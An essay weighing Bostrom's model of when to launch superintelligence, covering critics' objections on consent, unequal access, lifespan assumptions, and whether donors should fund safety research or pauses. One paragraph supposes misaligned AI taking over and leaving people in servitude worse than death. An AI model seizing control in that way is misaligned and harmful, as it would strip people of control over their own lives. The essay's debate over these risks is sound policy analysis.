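According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The commenter who found the misprint used this to construct a counterexample, in which a policy is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen by lot, and gives the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, so the policy passes the simple test, just as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone does. Most people would find the policy monstrous, yet it is better for later generations than the gamble, because 240 million survivors could rebuild.

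Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lifespans. These points are reasonable, but each depends on something other than average life expectancy, so they also count against using that measure to choose a launch date.

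### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while readers such as Dario Amodei may take them as encouragement. Häggström points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model at a 95% risk. This is the result without discounting if safety research makes no progress, but with a 3% discount rate the best choice in that case is never to launch.

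Häggström's objection about consent is stronger. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would expose all eight billion people to the risk, whether or not they agreed. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom has said in reply to a similar criticism that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That defends the calculation but leaves open whether anyone may act on it.

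Kulveit, who works on gradual disempowerment, objected in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom thinks concern for children and concern for elderly parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, roughly cancel out. He accepts that many people don't want the world to end, but leaves that wish for a separate analysis of existential risk.

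That omission matters because people alive now have the wish. Apart from the years of life lost, the model treats eight billion deaths spread over a century much like eight billion deaths in an afternoon. But as Mogensen observed, if humanity survives, the dead leave others behind. Someone can care about that difference without thinking that unborn people have any claim to exist.

Even a modest concern of this kind changes the result. The commenter who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,008 more years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. It is uncertain how many people would make this sacrifice. Another commenter doubted that people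 care much about distant descendants, citing falling birth rates and the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad.

### Will anyone live 1,400 years?

Bostrom admits he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the argument. He also calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. But the figure applies only if a successful launch ends ageing for everyone. If there were only a one-in-ten chance of that, and life expectancy otherwise stayed at 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If AI didn't lengthen or improve lives at all, no risk would be worth taking.

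Unequal access is a harder problem for an argument based on averages. If one person in ten got the treatment, the average would again be 176 years, but the other nine would face the same risk of death and gain nothing. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, enough to justify a risk of about one in 80,000.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. Bostrom models this by letting the death rate fall to its post-launch level as soon as the system exists. Under that assumption, the best pause is nearly 34 years in one scenario with an 80% initial risk and a 1.5% discount rate. He says such a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

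In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Because misaligned AI might take over without killing everyone, Bostrom infers that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. Commenters replied that a takeover, or a small group controlling an obedient AI, could leave people in servitude worse than death. A donor who shares that fear should accept less risk than the models imply, even if the donor doesn't care about later generations.

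### Paying for safety and paying for delay

Safety research and campaigns for a long pause can both lower existential risk. But during a pause, some people now alive would die of causes that superintelligence might have prevented, while research on controlling AI systems can lower the risk without postponing anything.

Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation, about as many as die worldwide in five days. If a campaign achieves this but delays superintelligence by a month, five million people die during the delay. If a successful launch would have saved most of them, the campaign does more harm than good for people now alive. A longtermist would give the delay little weight, but a donor who counts only people now alive and expects AI to end ageing needs an estimate of the delay as well as the cost per basis point.

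Faster safety research can also shorten the best wait before launch. In the undiscounted model with a 50% initial risk, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is about 3%. Donors who want superintelligence soon therefore have a strong reason to fund safety work.

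Testing is useful to both kinds of donor, though they may disagree about what to do with the results. Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to eight scenarios, and the tests improved the expected outcome in all of them. In one, they lengthened the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results allowed a launch two years earlier on average, but the average risk rose from 15.4% to 16.9%. A longtermist would probably want to use the tests only to decide when to wait longer.

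Someone who counts only present people could also fund preparations for a short pause near the end of AI development. A company with a lead over its rivals could use the extra time for precautions, though Bostrom thinks current leads are a few months at most. If American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom is much warier of an open-ended international ban, which might become permanent.

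The actual death rate strengthens the case for a pause of several years, but the 32-year wait in the longtermist calculation would still deprive many people now alive of their chance of a longer life. A donor who counts only those people might therefore support alignment research but not a moratorium that long. A donor who doesn't expect AI to extend lives or greatly improve them has little reason to hurry, and could support a long pause for the sake of people now alive.
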